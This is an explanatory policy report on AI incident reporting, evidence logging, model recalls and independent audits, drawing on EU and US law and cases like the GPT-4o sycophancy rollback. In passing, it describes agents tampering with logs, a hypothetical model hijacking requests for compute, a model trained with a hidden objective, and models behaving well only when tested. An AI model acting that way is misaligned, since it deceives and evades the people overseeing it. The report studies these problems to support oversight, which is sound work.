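| 1 March, 13:30 | The company saves a copy of the system, then blocks answers about methotrexate doses and refers users to a pharmacist | The location of the copy; who approved the block |
| 2 March, 16:00 | A search finds the error in 212 conversations since an update on 15 February, and two earlier complaints that staff had closed as "inaccurate answer"; the company warns the users | The search method and results; the warning |
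| 5 March, 10:00 | The company sends its first report to the AI Office | The first seven fields, with the cause marked as unknown |
| 19 March, 15:00 | Investigators find that the update had rewarded simple daily schedules in training, and that the tests before release included no weekly drugs | The root-cause analysis |
| 2 April, 10:00 | The company updates the AI Office, four weeks after the first report | The intermediate report |
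| 8 April, 17:00 | A repaired model answers 3,000 questions about weekly drugs without a dangerous error | The questions and answers; the old model's results on the same questions |
| 12 April, 09:00 | The company releases the repaired model, removes the block and tells its business customers | The release approval; the notice |
| 10 May, 09:00 | Four weeks of monitoring show no recurrence | The monitoring data; approval by someone who did not work on the repair |
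| 12 May, 10:00 | The company sends its final report, ahead of the 11 June deadline | All nine fields |

The company must keep its last documents until at least May 2032. The rules do not require the four weeks of monitoring, the 3,000 questions or the independent approval, but without them the file would show only that the company had changed the model.

If either of the two earlier complaints mentioned an injury, the AI Office might argue that the 15 days for a first report began when that complaint arrived. That risk may tempt the company to leave the complaints out of its records, but they also show that its support staff need a better way to recognise dangerous medical advice.

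### Private, scattered and missing evidence

The company in the example could warn 212 users only because it had kept their conversations for at least two weeks. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and EU data protection law does not let a company keep personal data longer than it needs to. That law can also override the six-month minimum for keeping logs. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes identify people even after their names have been removed.

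One compromise is to delete ordinary conversations quickly and keep only those linked to a sign of a fault. This works well when somebody notices the fault promptly, but if the first complaint comes after three months, the earlier conversations will be gone. If the provider kept model versions, settings and anonymous error counts for longer, it could still work out when the fault began, but it could no longer find the people affected.

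Evidence may also be split between organizations. A hospital might use a software firm's medication chatbot that runs on an AI laboratory's model. If a patient fell ill, the hospital would know who it was, the software firm would have the instructions it gave the model, and the laboratory would know which version answered. For high-risk systems, the act requires providers and deployers to keep logs only if they control them, so neither may have all the evidence. The European Commission says in its draft guidance that a deployer should tell the provider about a serious incident within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties, including reporting the incident, even though it may know little about the model.

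Contracts can reduce this problem by requiring all three companies to log the same reference number for each request and to preserve related records when any of them raises an alarm. Few developers publish much about tracing their models through other companies' products. Of the frameworks Sidhu and colleagues compared, only Microsoft's and Nvidia's explicitly covered such tracing.

AI agents spread the evidence across even more systems, because one agent may read an email on one company's system, run code on another's and change a file on a third's. Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had to follow hundreds of agents, which had also tried to tamper with logs. Sidhu and colleagues recommend restricting access to logs and storing them in a form that reveals unauthorised changes. For agents, providers should also keep the logs where the agent cannot write to them.

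A complete log shows what an agent did but may not explain why. A framework by Ezell and colleagues, as described by Sidhu and colleagues, divides the possible causes into the system (such as its training data), the context (such as malicious instructions or access to a tool), and errors of reasoning (such as misreading a request). Several causes may combine, but investigators can use these categories to decide which records to look for.

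Sometimes nobody can find the cause of a failure. Engineers can often trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines of code, but a model's answer comes from billions of numbers that nobody set by hand. The same question may also produce a safe answer once and a dangerous one later. A provider can complete the Code's root-cause field by identifying the outputs, the inputs and the safeguards that failed, without explaining the model's inner workings.

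This standard is realistic, but it makes it easy to present a plausible guess as a finding. In the methotrexate case, the investigators could test their explanation by training a copy of the model without the reward for daily schedules and checking whether the error disappeared. If such a test is too expensive or is inconclusive, the provider should record the cause as unknown and describe the change that stopped the dangerous answers. It should then rerun the 3,000 questions on every new version, because a later update could bring the fault back.

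## Can an AI model be recalled?

A provider can recall a model that runs only on its own computers, usually within hours or days, but not one whose weights the public has downloaded or thieves have copied. The European Commission gained the power to demand the recall of a general-purpose model in August 2026 but had not used it by early December. The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois neither require recalls nor give anyone the power to order them.

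### The European Union's powers

The EU AI Act defines withdrawal (stopping further supply) and recall (taking back or disabling what is already in use) only for AI systems. It lets the Commission seek the recall of a general-purpose model, but doesn't say what that means. Suppose a software firm has built a contract-checking tool on a laboratory's model. If the model runs on the laboratory's servers, the laboratory can disable the tool by cutting off the firm's access. If the firm has its own copy of the model, it is unclear whether a recall would require the laboratory to make the firm delete it.

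The provider of a high-risk system has to act first if the system breaks the rules. The European Commission's *Article 20* requires the provider to act immediately but lets it choose the measure "as appropriate", so it can repair the system instead of recalling it if the repair is enough. If a system follows every rule but is still dangerous, a national authority can demand corrective measures under the European Commission's *Article 82*.

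The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out the main national power. If an authority finds that a risky system breaks the act, it must give the company at most 15 working days to repair, withdraw or recall it. If the company does not, the authority can ban or recall the system in its own country. The Commission and other national authorities then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case involves a practice that the act prohibits. If none of them objects, the measure counts as justified, and authorities elsewhere in the EU must restrict the system too. An authority could use this power against "nudifier" apps, which make realistic nude images of people without their consent. According to Orrick, the EU's ban on these apps began on 2 December 2026, a year before the first high-risk rules.

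The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the AI Office the same powers over the systems it supervises, such as an AI lab's own chatbot. The Office must notify the national authority before it orders a withdrawal or recall. If the company disobeys, the Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, that is about $2.7 million a day.

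*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate, but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. It would normally try other steps first, and in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* it calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice". A provider can also offer its own safety measures, which the Commission can make binding before closing the case. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to how the EU settles competition cases, and warns that accepting vague promises would show providers that the Office wants to avoid confrontation.

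No EU authority has announced a recall under any of these powers. On 11 September 2026, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously raised this possibility publicly in connection with specific incidents. The closest precedent comes from data protection law. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks.

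Taking a model off the market does not stop its developer from using it internally. A recall would have done little about the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, because OpenAI had not released the prototype that mainly drove it.

### Recalls in the United States

California, New York and Illinois can fine a large developer if its frontier AI framework includes a promise to withdraw a model and it breaks that promise, but their laws do not require the developer to make such a promise.

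SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from training a model until they had the ability to shut it down completely. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The shutdown requirement would have covered only copies under the developer's control, not weights that other people had downloaded.

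US regulators have firmer powers over cars and medical devices. The table compares these powers with the rules for AI. The FDA regulates food, drugs and medical devices in the US.

| Product | The company's own duty | Who can force a recall | Does a software repair count as a recall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, US | Report a safety defect within five working days and fix it free of charge | NHTSA | Yes |
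| Medical devices, US | Report within ten working days any repair or removal meant to reduce a health risk | FDA | Yes, if the device breaks the law |
| High-risk AI systems, EU | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules | National authorities or the AI Office | No, it is a separate kind of corrective action |
| General-purpose models, EU | Signatories of the Code of Practice agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if its risks are unacceptable | The Commission | The act does not define recall for models |
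| Frontier models in California, New York and Illinois | None | Nobody, under these laws | Does not apply |

In American usage, a recall includes a repair, so Waymo could recall its driverless vehicles in November 2026 and plan to fix them with new software. Under the AI Act, the software fix would be a correction, and a recall would mean disabling the cars or taking them out of service.

An American recall does not guarantee that a repair exists or works. Rivers reported that one of the two faults in Waymo's November recalls had no fix yet. After Waymo's earlier recall over school buses, NHTSA had to ask whether the new software had solved the problem. But Waymo had to describe each fault publicly, and the regulator could follow up. A chatbot provider that replaces a faulty model generally has no duty to disclose what was wrong with it.

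### A model on the provider's own computers

The first full account of how a developer could restrict a model after release came from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*. They describe five kinds of measure:

- blocking particular users, or admitting only approved ones
- limiting how often people can use the model
- removing features or filtering dangerous answers
- prohibiting certain uses
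- shutting the model down, temporarily or for good

A provider can quickly apply any of these measures to a model on its own servers, because every request passes through those servers. In 2016, Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it was posting offensive messages. In 2022, Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientists that made up facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it.

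A shutdown cannot take back answers that people have already received. If a user has obtained the design of a dangerous virus and passed it on, closing the account will not contain the damage, though it may prevent further harm.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o that had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too readily. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that users had complained widely and that some of the model's answers had supported outright delusions.

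In an early explanation, OpenAI attributed the model's flattery to several changes that each seemed beneficial but combined badly. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and together the changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

Before the release, automated tests looked good and a small group of trial users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead.

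The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Some users had the faulty version for up to five days, and most of that time passed before the rollback began, so faster detection would have helped more than a faster rollback.

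OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as possible reasons to block a release, even if trial users liked the model. It also said it would test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025), who had found the company's first statement "relatively thin", compared the longer one to a good report on a service outage. The longer statement is still OpenAI's own account, and no outside body confirmed that the rollback had solved the problem.

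### A model inside customers' products

Many companies build products on a model they access through the provider's API. The provider can cut these companies off as quickly as it can cut off its own users, but their products may then stop working. For example, if a provider shut down the model behind a hospital's medication chatbot, patients could no longer get answers from it.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing on a fallback in advance for services where an interruption could cause serious harm. The provider might keep the model running for those services alone or move them to an earlier version. Otherwise, the customer could switch to ordinary software or human staff. A hospital, for example, might send patients' questions to a pharmacist.

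A provider whose contract guarantees 99.9% availability may also feel pressure to bring back a dangerous model too soon. O'Brien and colleagues suggest exempting such emergencies from the guarantee and adding a clause that lets the provider restrict the model.

A recall takes longer when a business partner, such as a cloud company, runs its own copy of the weights. The provider can require the partner to disable its copy but has to rely on the partner to do it. A recall also doesn't remove anything customers have already made with the model, including code and smaller models trained on its answers.

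### A model on users' devices

Some models run directly on a phone, laptop or car. To recall one, the provider must send an update or a disabling command to every device. This is relatively easy for Waymo, which operates its own fleet. But a phone may be offline, its owner may refuse updates, or its manufacturer may control when they go out. If 100 million phones had a faulty model and 95% of them installed the update within a month, five million would still have the faulty model then.

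The provider could design the model to stop working unless the device had contacted the provider's servers in the past week. The model would then fail whenever the device was offline for longer than that, although offline use is one of the main reasons to put a model on a device. An attacker who took over the servers might also be able to disable every copy at once. A skilled user may be able to extract the model and run it elsewhere without this check.

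### A model with public or stolen weights

O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their proposals because restrictions on such models are "largely unenforceable". The developer of an open model can delete the files from its own site and ask platforms such as Hugging Face to do the same, perhaps within hours. It can also warn users, and cautious companies may stop using the model. But anyone who has a copy can keep it, share it and remove its safeguards. Under the AI Act's definitions, the developer could withdraw the model, at least partly, but not recall it.

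Companies that rent out computing power have some influence over the copies of a model that remain after a recall. The largest models need expensive data-centre hardware, so a cloud company could refuse to run one that it knew to be stolen or dangerous. It would first have to recognise the model, and thieves could alter the model to disguise it. Thieves could also use their own hardware or a provider in another country. Small models run on an ordinary laptop, so cloud companies can't stop people from running them.

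EU legislators seem to have recognised part of the problem. For systems that people misuse to make sexual images of others without consent, a recital in the Digital Omnibus says that corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and it mentions open-source releases. A provider that published its weights may therefore have to do less after misuse than one that kept control of its system.

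One developer's leak can also force another to shut down its model. In a scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, the weights of a powerful model leak, and attackers use that model to get past the safety filters on a different company's model. The second company cuts off all access to its model, even for trusted customers, because the attackers might break into those customers' accounts.

### What a provider has to prepare

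A provider can recall a model quickly only if it has prepared. The following list draws mainly on O'Brien and colleagues:

- **A register of versions and customers.** The provider needs to know which version each customer uses, who holds copies of the weights, and which customers run critical services.
- **A tested earlier version.** It must still work with customers' products, and the provider needs enough computing power to run it for everyone.
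- **Authority to act.** Someone on duty must be able to restrict or shut down the model, with clear rules on when to do so.
- **Notice to dependants.** The provider should contact safety-critical customers first, then other businesses, then individual users.
- **Rehearsal.** Staff should practise the plan, including how to respond to faults that nobody has foreseen.

Another scenario by O'Brien and colleagues shows why staff on duty need the authority to shut a model down. At one in the morning, a model begins to hijack other users' requests to gain computing power for its own task. When customers mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential users. The model keeps misbehaving, and the company's chief executive and head of security are asleep. Because the company's plan allows it, the team leader on duty shuts the model down completely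 instead of letting the fault continue until somebody wakes a manager.

Later work has added little to the method. A 2024 follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, repeats the same range of measures and treats them as one layer of defence among several, supported by constant logging and monitoring. The main additions have been legal, through the Commission's powers and the Code of Practice. The AI Act also requires that people who supervise high-risk systems be able to interrupt them, for example with a stop button, but pressing the button in one hospital does not stop the same system in another. Neither the act nor the three state laws expressly require the provider of a general model to show in advance that it could recall the model.

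### When a recall does harm

If an ambulance service relies on a model to rank emergency calls, suddenly shutting the model down could lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues expect such dependence to grow as more people use models for more sensitive tasks. Under American law, the FDA may not order a medical device back from hospitals if it determines that removing the device would create a greater health risk than leaving it in use. An AI regulator would need a similar rule, and would need to know which services depend on the model.

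The earlier version may also have faults. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update, so the version they restored was better but may still have had the problem. An older model may also be easier to trick because it lacks later repairs to the safeguards. In the hijacked-requests scenario, the company refuses to restore any earlier model until it has checked it for the same behaviour.

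Providers also have commercial reasons to delay a recall. A shutdown can lead to refunds, bad publicity and the loss of customers to less cautious competitors. Users may object as well. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, many people protested, and the company soon restored it for paying customers.

Because of these drawbacks, a limited measure is preferable when it is enough. In the methotrexate example, the company blocked questions about one drug and kept the rest of the chatbot running. A limited measure is riskier when nobody knows what caused the fault, because it may also affect answers that the block does not cover.

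### Should weights stay private unless the developer can recall them?

Developers have no reliable way to recall a model's weights once they are published. A rule that let them publish only the weights they could recall would therefore, in practice, ban publishing weights.

Supporters of such a rule can argue that testing before release always misses something. O'Brien and colleagues add that a model can become more dangerous after release, as people find better ways to prompt it or connect it to other tools. A provider that still controls the model can respond to these discoveries. GPT-4o passed OpenAI's tests, but the company found the fault within days and reversed it. If a published model turned out to give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, the developer could not reverse the release.

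Opponents of a ban on publishing model weights can point out that public weights let a hospital process patient records without sending them to another company, and let researchers study a model's inner workings in ways that an API does not allow. The developer also cannot take the model away from its customers. A ban would prevent little harm if equally capable weights were already public, and a ban in California or the EU would not stop developers elsewhere from publishing theirs.

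The case for a ban is weak when a model adds little to what people can already do with other public models, but much stronger when a single misuse could kill thousands of people and no comparable model is public. Lawmakers could limit the ban to models with such capabilities, though they would need tests that reliably identify those models.

A less restrictive option is a staged release, in which the developer would offer the model through its own servers for several months and publish the weights only if it found no fault that would have justified a recall. OpenAI did something similar in 2019, when it released larger and larger versions of its language model GPT-2 over about nine months. A staged release would probably catch faults that appear in ordinary use, as GPT-4o's did. It would be less likely to reveal what people could do after removing the safeguards and retraining the model,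 so the developer would have to test for that separately before publishing the weights.

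## Do independent audits reduce harm?

Independent audits can reduce harm, but nobody has shown that audits of AI developers do. The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories polluted less after they could no longer choose and pay their own auditors. Elsewhere, auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audited approved dangerous breast implants and accounts with €1.9 billion missing. Both the Illinois law and the White House accord let AI developers choose their own auditors.

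### What would count as evidence?

An audit reduces harm if fewer people are hurt, or people are hurt less badly, than they would have been without it. The number of faults an auditor finds does not measure this, because the company may never repair them, or may have repaired others before the visit because it expected an audit.

Even counts of harm can mislead. Levine (2012) gave Congress an example from the late 1980s in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. After the workplace safety regulator fined a few very large US factories millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, factories of that size reported more than twice as many injuries because they had begun to record more of the injuries that occurred. A good AI audit might also increase the number of reported incidents at first.

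No published study compares the harm caused by audited AI developers with the harm caused by similar unaudited ones. The nearest evidence concerns product errors. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests of software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The software was wrong for 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women, depending on the company. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the tests that August, the error rates had fallen to between 2% and 17%. Amazon and Kairos, which the first tests had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23%. Bad publicity probably spurred the first three companies to improve, but there are no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, so they may have improved too. Both studies were external tests of products on sale, not audits of the companies.

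Another experiment tested whether auditors can find a fault. In March 2025, Anthropic described how it had trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could use the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. This supports giving auditors such access, but finding a planted fault in an experiment does not show that audits prevent harm.

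### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the best study of independent auditors, a randomised experiment in Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

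Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly. Many auditors apparently did not take all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

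- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched those of the engineers earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

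Towards the end of the experiment, the engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of their readings as just below the limit, while only 19% of the engineers' readings were in that range.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the engineers did. Under the new system, the gap was about five points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so hiring better auditors does not alone explain the improvement.

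When the researchers measured pollution at the plants again, about six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). One measure of water pollution, for example, averaged 191 milligrams per litre at some of the plants, against a limit of 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations in that measure would be about 43 milligrams per litre, a substantial drop that would still leave the average far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

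The dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions. They also had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator usually threatened to close plants that exceeded the limit more than tenfold, or cut off their power, but rarely did so for small breaches. Better audits therefore seem to have worked by giving accurate information to a regulator willing to act on it.

The finding on pollution is less secure than the finding on honesty. It depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect was only 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations, though they think those readings were genuine. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

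The experiment compared two kinds of audit, so it does not show how much better an ordinary audit is than none. It also cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but the researchers did not test it separately. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For instance, a higher fee might achieve little if nobody checked the readings, because the auditor could keep the extra money and still invent the readings.

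### Government safety inspectors

Two studies of workplace safety in the United States measure harm to people directly, but the inspectors were public officials, not private auditors. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that it had not inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces (plausible range 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. They found no sign that inspections cost jobs or drove companies out of business.

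The researchers avoided the problem with injury records by counting workers' compensation claims, which an inspection gives companies no new reason to file. Levine called the study a randomised trial, the "gold standard", but a Department of Labor review rated its evidence as moderate. California had picked workplaces at random, but the researchers did not know the full list it had picked from, so they had to build their own comparison group.

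Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, similarly found that each randomly allocated federal inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. They calculated that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection was likely to help most. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, the programme already concentrated on workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, so inspections of safer workplaces might prevent fewer injuries.

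These inspectors enforced legal safety standards and no employer had hired them, so the studies are better evidence for an inspectorate with legal powers than for a private auditor paid by a developer.

### What makes auditors find or miss problems?

Large clothing and electronics brands send private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits in 66 countries. By comparing different audits of the same factory, they could partly separate the auditors' behaviour from the state of the factory.

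Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did. They also reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Better-trained teams reported more violations, and mixed teams of men and women reported 7% more than all-male teams. Auditors reported slightly more violations on unannounced visits, but the difference could have been due to chance.

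These effects are modest. The average audit found 6.5 violations, so an 8% drop is about half a violation. The researchers did not assign auditors or payment methods at random, and they counted violations found rather than injuries. Still, the result on payment is consistent with the Gujarat experiment. Audits can also miss the most serious hazards. In 2012, a factory in Pakistan burned down weeks after auditors had certified it, and hundreds of workers died, some behind locked exits and barred windows.

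### Breast implants and missing billions

From about 2001, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Around 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, which proved at least twice as likely to rupture as other brands. Throughout this period, TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company that PIP had chosen and paid, approved PIP's quality system.

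TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone and the records that mentioned it. The auditors mainly examined procedures and documents, and did not test the gel in finished implants. PIP's purchase records might have shown that it bought too little medical gel for the number of implants it made. French officials exposed the fraud in March 2010, when they inspected the factory after surgeons reported ruptures. The EU has since required unannounced audits of makers of higher-risk medical devices at least once every five years.

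Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. The money was supposedly in Asian bank accounts managed by a trustee. For several years, EY reportedly relied on documents from the trustee and Wirecard instead of confirming the balance directly with the bank. Journalists' allegations led Wirecard's supervisory board to have a second firm, KPMG, examine the company. KPMG reported that it could not verify much of Wirecard's business. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients for two years.

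In both cases, the auditor trusted evidence that the company could control. An AI developer could deceive its auditor in the same way by choosing which logs to hand over or preparing a special version of a model for testing. This would be harder if the auditor repeated a sample of the tests on the model that customers use.

### New York's audits of hiring software

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. An employer that uses software to score or rank applicants must commission an audit every year, publish the results, and tell applicants about the software. The auditor compares the rates at which the software selects people of different races and sexes.

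Five months later, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that they found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. We can't infer that the other employers broke the law, because it applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two companies can use identical software and reach different conclusions. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, where outsiders can confirm that a company has complied but can't confirm that it has failed to.

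Nearly all the published audits met a rule of thumb in American employment law, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's. If the software passes 50% of men, for example, it should pass at least 40% of women. The software may be fair, but employers with bad results may also have kept them private. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers as suggesting that lawyers may consider breaking the audit law less risky than publishing evidence that could support a discrimination claim. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, and a lawsuit could cost far more.

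The law also does not require an employer to stop using software that fails the test. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and found that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime, partly because it left key terms unclear. Auditors also often lacked the data they needed, because it belonged to the software vendor and the law applied only to the employer.

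The State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company that sells compliance help, gives some of the review's figures. The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same group. The city relied on complaints to enforce the law but received only two in two years. Only three of the 12 test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline reached the right office.

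Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) explains that the responsible agency has also become generally more aggressive under a new commissioner. Tougher enforcement may lead more employers to publish audits, but someone would still have to measure whether hiring had become fairer.

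### The EU's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. As in Illinois, the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the fee may not depend on the result. The EU adds a requirement that the company explain, within a month of receiving recommendations, how it will carry them out or why it will not.

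The first audit reports came out in late 2024, mostly from large accounting firms. In many of them, the auditor found that a platform had failed to meet some of its obligations, so auditors do sometimes report failures by the companies that pay them. Platforms responded by listing changes to their procedures, such as clearer records or new internal checks. Where duties were vague, some auditors judged compliance by the platform's own interpretation, and an Illinois audit could have the same weakness.

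Nobody has shown that these audits made users safer. All the largest platforms came under the rules at about the same time, so there is no similar unaudited group to compare them with. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, but it had opened that investigation in December 2023, before the first audit reports existed.

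### Which features have support?

The Gujarat reforms are the only changes to private auditing supported by a randomised experiment, which tested them as a package. The table compares these reforms, and some other features, with the rules for AI developers.

| Feature | Evidence | Illinois audit | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the company assigns the auditor | Part of the Gujarat package | No | No |
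| Payment does not come from the company | Part of the Gujarat package; in supply chains, auditors found less when suppliers paid | No, but the fee may not depend on the result | No such term published |
| A second team repeats some of the checks | Part of the Gujarat package | No | No such term published |
| Auditors earn more for accuracy | Part of the Gujarat package; reports also changed when the bonus began | No | No such term published |
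| An authority acts on bad results | Plants facing the harshest sanctions in Gujarat cut pollution most | The attorney general can seek fines | No penalty set |
| Auditors have good training | Better-trained supply-chain auditors found more | Auditor must be competent | No such term published |
| The company changes auditors regularly | Returning supply-chain auditors found slightly less | Not required | No such term published |
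| The public can read the results | No causal evidence from New York or the EU | Summary and redacted report | No such term published |

The evidence for Illinois's design is therefore weakest on its most important feature, which is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Its rules against financial ties are sensible, but Gujarat had safeguards too, and auditors there still invented readings. The accord promises even less, though a signatory could voluntarily do more, for example by letting a body it does not control select the auditor.

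Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of just checking the ones the company prefers. The Gujarat experiment supports changing how auditors are paid, but only in combination with independent checks.

### Would the results carry over to AI?

The conflict of interest probably carries over to AI. Duflo and colleagues believe it exists wherever a company hires its own auditor, and an AI laboratory has as much reason as a textile factory to want a favourable report. They also suggest that other industries may differ, because an auditor with a valuable reputation has more to lose from a false report, and one who needs a long time to understand a client may have to stay for more than a year. Both points could apply to AI, and the second might lead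 a regulator to assign auditors for several years at a time.

Measurement is a bigger obstacle. Two engineers can sample the same chimney and compare their numbers because they agree on what to measure and on the legal limit, but AI researchers have no such agreed measures. Plants can run their filters only on the day of an audit, but a model that recognises tests could behave well in every one, including the repeat tests, so the second team would confirm a wrong result.

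In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked at the plants. Assigning auditors at random would achieve less in AI, because there are few auditors to choose from.

The small number of developers also makes it hard to test whether audits work. Suppose ten developers each have a serious incident once every five years, and audits halve that rate. If a regulator audited five chosen at random, it would expect one incident every two years in the audited group and one a year in the other. A standard statistical test would need about 45 years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Catastrophes, which the state laws mainly address, should be much rarer.

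Regulators could learn sooner how well audits detect faults by testing the auditors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Anthropic's experiment with the hidden objective worked similarly. A regulator could have developers plant known faults in test models, safety records or monitoring systems. The regulator could then publish how many each auditor found. An auditor could still become good at finding planted faults and miss real ones, so the regulator would have to keep changing the faults it plants.

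## Do incident reporting and recalls reduce harm?

Incident reporting and recalls can reduce harm, but the measured effects are modest, and none concern general-purpose AI models. By one estimate, US laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches reduced identity theft by about 6%, while another study found no effect. More recalls of a car model were associated with slightly fewer accidents. Confidential reports in aviation have led to many specific repairs, but nobody knows how many crashes they have prevented. Counts of AI incidents have risen quickly, but they cannot show whether AI has become more dangerous.

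### Four ways a report could prevent harm

In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

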